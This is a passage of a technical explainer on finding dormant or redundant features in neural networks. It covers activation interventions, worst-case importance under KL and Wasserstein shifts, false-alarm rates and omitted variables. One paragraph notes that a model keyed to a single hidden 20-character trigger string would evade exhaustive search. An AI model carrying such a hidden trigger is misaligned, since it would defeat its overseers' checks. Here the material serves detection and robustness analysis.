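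So a developer can sometimes identify a redundant shortcut before it fails, even if it agrees with the core feature on every training example. The training data alone was not enough for this, because the fact that a lake is not part of a bird came from the language model that filtered the concepts. The list also contains only concepts that someone can name and that appear among the top key phrases, so it will probably omit rare ones. The researchers tested only three ImageNet concepts this way, so their results do not show how many of the others were false alarms.

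### Amplifying or separating internal features

An analyst can change a feature inside the network instead of writing a text or generating a picture that contains it. For the redundant logit 2a + 3b, the analyst can run the model on an input where a = b = 1 and replace its internal value for b with the one from an input where b = −1. The logit changes from 5 to −1, which shows that b would decide the answer when the two features disagree. For the suppressed feature in r + 5h − 5s, doubling h while holding s fixed gives r + 5h on familiar inputs, and h then decides the answer.

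Amplifying a rare feature has no effect on an input that lacks it, because any multiple of zero is zero. The analyst has to add the feature's direction to the activations instead, ideally at the size it has when the feature is present. If later layers don't use the feature, adding it produces no response at any size.

It helps to record the output with the feature set to several strengths. A large response within the feature's natural range suggests that an ordinary input could produce the same response. A response that appears only at much higher values is weaker evidence, as with Che and Li's latent for unfamiliar names.

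A model's internal state can be unnatural even when each feature is within its natural range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with activations that fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They measured the same problem in real models with three common intervention methods, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. They also cite experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15.

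Altered activations that differ from natural ones are harmless if the difference does not affect later layers. But they can activate pathways that no natural input uses, and the model may then give the answer the analyst expected for the wrong reason. They may also have effects that appear only in contexts the analyst did not test. Grant and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a training objective that keeps altered activations close to natural ones.

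Staying close to familiar activations can miss dormant features. The state with a = 1 and b = −1 is also unnatural relative to the training data, but a shift might produce it. A strong response to such a state is therefore a reason to look for a real input that produces that state. If the analyst finds one, the dormant feature is real. If not, the response may be an artefact, or the search may have missed the right input.

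### Ranking features without naming the shift

These tests require someone to propose a feature or a change. An analyst with no particular shift in mind could instead ask how important each feature might become under any shift of a limited size. A common measure of size is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*,

KL(P, P₀) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/P₀(x))

where P₀ is the training distribution, P is the new one, and the sum runs over all possible inputs. It is zero if the two are identical. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*.

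Let |φ_j| be the size of feature j's contribution on an input. The feature's worst-case importance at distance r is its largest possible average contribution:

W_j(r) = max E_P|φ_j|, over all P with KL(P, P₀) ≤ r

This seems to require a search through every possible distribution. But a theorem by Hu and Hong, which *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) states in a simple form, turns it into a search for one number:

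W_j(r) = min over λ > 0 of { λr + λ·log E_P₀[exp(|φ_j|/λ)] }

The right-hand side uses only the training distribution. Solving it also gives the worst shift, which reweights each input in proportion to exp(|φ_j|/λ) and so makes inputs where the feature contributes most much more common.

For the logit a + 10b, with b present in one input in 10,000, the cost of making b present in half of all inputs is

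½·log(0.5/0.0001) + ½·log(0.5/0.9999) ≈ 4.26 − 0.35 ≈ 3.9 nats

In the formula, the best λ at that distance is about 1.09. The two terms are then 4.25 and 0.75. Their sum is 5, which is the mean contribution of b when half of the inputs contain it. The table gives the distances of other shifts.

| Share of inputs containing b | Cost in nats | Mean contribution of b | Mean contribution of a |
|---|---|---|---|
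| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 2 | 3.9 | 5 | 1 |
| All | 9.2 | 10 | 1 |

An ordinary average ranks b far below a, but b ranks above a once the allowed shift exceeds 0.6 nats. A shift of 0.6 nats is about the size of the change from a fair coin to one that lands heads 98 per cent of the time.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, ask the opposite question: how small a shift would reverse the sign of a statistic? Their score is

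s = exp(−smallest KL divergence that brings the statistic to zero)

so a value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough. If the statistic is a's mean contribution minus b's, then s = exp(−0.6), or about 0.55. They suggest treating values above 0.6 as a warning, which b would narrowly avoid. They also intend the score mainly for ranking, and say that a sensible threshold depends on how much the data are likely to change.

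The same paper applies the score to Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with almost identical regression lines and p-values. The scores for the slope were 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. The fourth dataset therefore counts as perfectly stable, even though all but one of its points have the same x-value and the slope depends entirely on the remaining point. The method only reweights existing points, and no reweighting can flatten this line. It therefore misses shifts that bring new data, where a single observation beside the isolated point could change the slope drastically.

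### Features that never occurred

Ranking by Kullback-Leibler divergence has the same limit. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains that the divergence is infinite if the new distribution gives any probability to something that had none before. Introducing a feature that never occurred in training therefore requires infinite divergence, so the feature's worst-case importance stays at zero for every finite r. In practice, a feature that occurs in the training distribution but not in the analyst's sample also gets zero importance.

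Redundant features have this problem even though they are always present. If a and b never disagree in training, no reweighting of the training data can produce a shift in which they do. The worst-case ranking can use interventional scores, which give b more weight than a, but that difference comes from artificial inputs, not from the reweighted data.

Other distances allow new inputs. The *1-Wasserstein distance* measures how much probability has to move and how far. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* shows that for some functions, including any that are linear, the worst-case average within a distance r is

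ordinary average + r × the function's steepest slope

For the logit a + 10b, this gives contribution sizes of 1 + r for a and 10r for b if b has never occurred, so b would overtake a at r = 1/9. But the calculation works because the example is linear and its slopes are known. A deep network's steepest slope may be at an input that could never occur, and the ranking also depends on the units used to measure each feature.

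*Total variation distance*, which measures only how much probability moves, has a similar drawback. The worst shift moves some probability to whichever possible input gives the largest value, however strange that input is. The analyst's choice of which inputs count as possible can then determine the ranking.

Allowing every shift of a given size can also make the results too pessimistic. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) notes that very small arbitrary shifts can usually change the sign of a statistic. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) addresses this by searching only among changes that an analyst can interpret and control. On an image task, this method found more damaging shifts than reweighting did, took far less time, and estimated the resulting accuracy more reliably. But it needs data on the variables that change,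 and its worst case will be too optimistic if the analyst leaves out a change that later happens.

### A thousand false alarms

Any method that searches a large network will produce candidates that turn out to be harmless. Suppose a network has 100,000 features, of which 20 are truly dormant in the sense that they would decide outputs under a plausible shift. A test detects 90 per cent of dormant features and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. The expected results are

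0.90 × 20 = 18 hits

0.01 × 99,980 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Fewer than one in 50 flagged features is dormant, and the test has missed two dormant features. The length of the list also does not show whether the network has any dormant features. If false alarms are independent, their number has a standard deviation of about 31, so 18 hits would be within the normal variation.

For half of the flagged features to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 5,500. Adding a second test with the same error rates would leave about 16 hits and ten false alarms if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. But two tests that both push activations into unnatural states may make many of the same mistakes. Combining a tail score with edits to real inputs would probably work better.

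*UNMASK* uses the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false discoveries when it tests many possible associations. This works because statisticians know how often an unrelated pattern would appear to predict a label by chance. Nobody has a comparable baseline for how strongly a harmless feature responds to amplification. An analyst could estimate one from random directions, or from networks known to have no planted shortcut, but real features might behave differently.

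A smaller search also produces fewer false alarms. But a filter like SHIFT's keeps only the latents with the largest effects on the training data, so it may discard the dormant ones.

### What training data and weights can settle

No amount of training data can distinguish two models that differ only where the data have no examples. Let f be any model, and suppose that features a and b are equal on every training input. For any number c, the model

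g = f + c(a − b)

gives the same output as f throughout training. If f = 2a + 3b and c = 1, then g = 3a + 2b. When a = 1 and b = −1, f gives −1 and g gives 1. They would remain indistinguishable with a billion more training examples, because the added term is zero on all of them. Any method that uses only the models' outputs on training data must therefore give the same verdict on both.

An analyst who can run the models on new inputs can overcome this particular obstacle with a single input on which a and b disagree. With access to the weights, the analyst can also read the coefficients in a model this simple. In a larger model, the analyst can follow gradients towards unusual inputs, change internal features, and look for directions that strongly affect later layers even if they are rarely active.

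A model's weights determine its output for every possible input, but nobody can check all of those inputs. If a model behaved differently only when it read one particular string of 20 keyboard characters, an exhaustive search would have to cover about 4 × 10³⁹ strings. An analyst might find the trigger faster by studying the weights, but only if the computation that detects it is easy enough to interpret.

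A developer also cannot tell from the weights which feature is the core one. The weights show that 2a + 3b will follow b when a and b disagree, but whether that is an error depends on what the label is supposed to mean. The weights also don't show which shift will happen. To anticipate that, the developer needs to know the task and the conditions in which people will use the model.

### Variables that the model does not represent

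A model can fail after a shift even if it has no dormant features. Suppose doctors at one hospital label borderline scans as healthy, while doctors at another label them as diseased. If the scans do not show which hospital they came from, a model trained at the first hospital will make errors at the second, and no change to its inputs or internal features will reveal the cause.

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) distinguishes two ways the relevant variable can be missing. It may be absent from the text, like the identity of the person who labelled the text, or it may be in the text but lost in the model's representation. The paper examines how such variables affect estimates of a model's performance on new, unlabelled data. The standard method gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new ones, so it corrects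 only for differences that the representation captures.

They prove that the resulting error in the estimated loss is at most

ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

The analyst can estimate two of these quantities from data. σ measures how poorly the observed variables predict the model's loss, and ν measures how large and uneven the weights on the old examples are. The other three describe the missing variables. C_Y reflects how much of the unexplained loss they would account for, C_D how much they would change the weights, and ρ how closely these two effects are related.

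For example, suppose the estimated loss is 0.20, with σ = 0.4 and ν = 1.5. The true loss is at most 0.26 if the product of the three unknown quantities is 0.1, and at most 0.50 if the product is 0.5. We cannot tell from the data which value is right. Lin and colleagues suggest roughly estimating the product by leaving out known variables and measuring their effect, but the variables that are actually missing could have a larger effect.

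They tested the method with GPT-4.1 on MATH, a collection of school competition problems, and on two altered versions, one with details such as the numbers changed and one that needed different reasoning. The standard adjustment overestimated the model's performance on both, and by more when the reasoning had changed. They also calculated the weights using several older language models and word lists. With most of these, the original problems and those that needed different reasoning appeared to overlap almost perfectly. A method that relied on such representations would detect little shift because they don't capture what changed.

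Assuming the worst about missing variables can reduce accuracy. In two text experiments, Lin and colleagues trained models to perform well under increasingly pessimistic assumptions, and accuracy on the new data first improved and then declined. The best value for the product of the unknown quantities was about 0.8 for rating the emotion in sentences but only 0.06 for detecting hate speech, so the best setting for one task would have been badly wrong for the other.

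The bound also assumes that every kind of new input had some chance of appearing in the old data. An analyst with labels from the new distribution can estimate how strong the missing variables are, but by then the shift has happened. Before the shift, someone has to know that a variable could matter, such as the hospital or, in the credit models, house prices, and collect data in which it varies.
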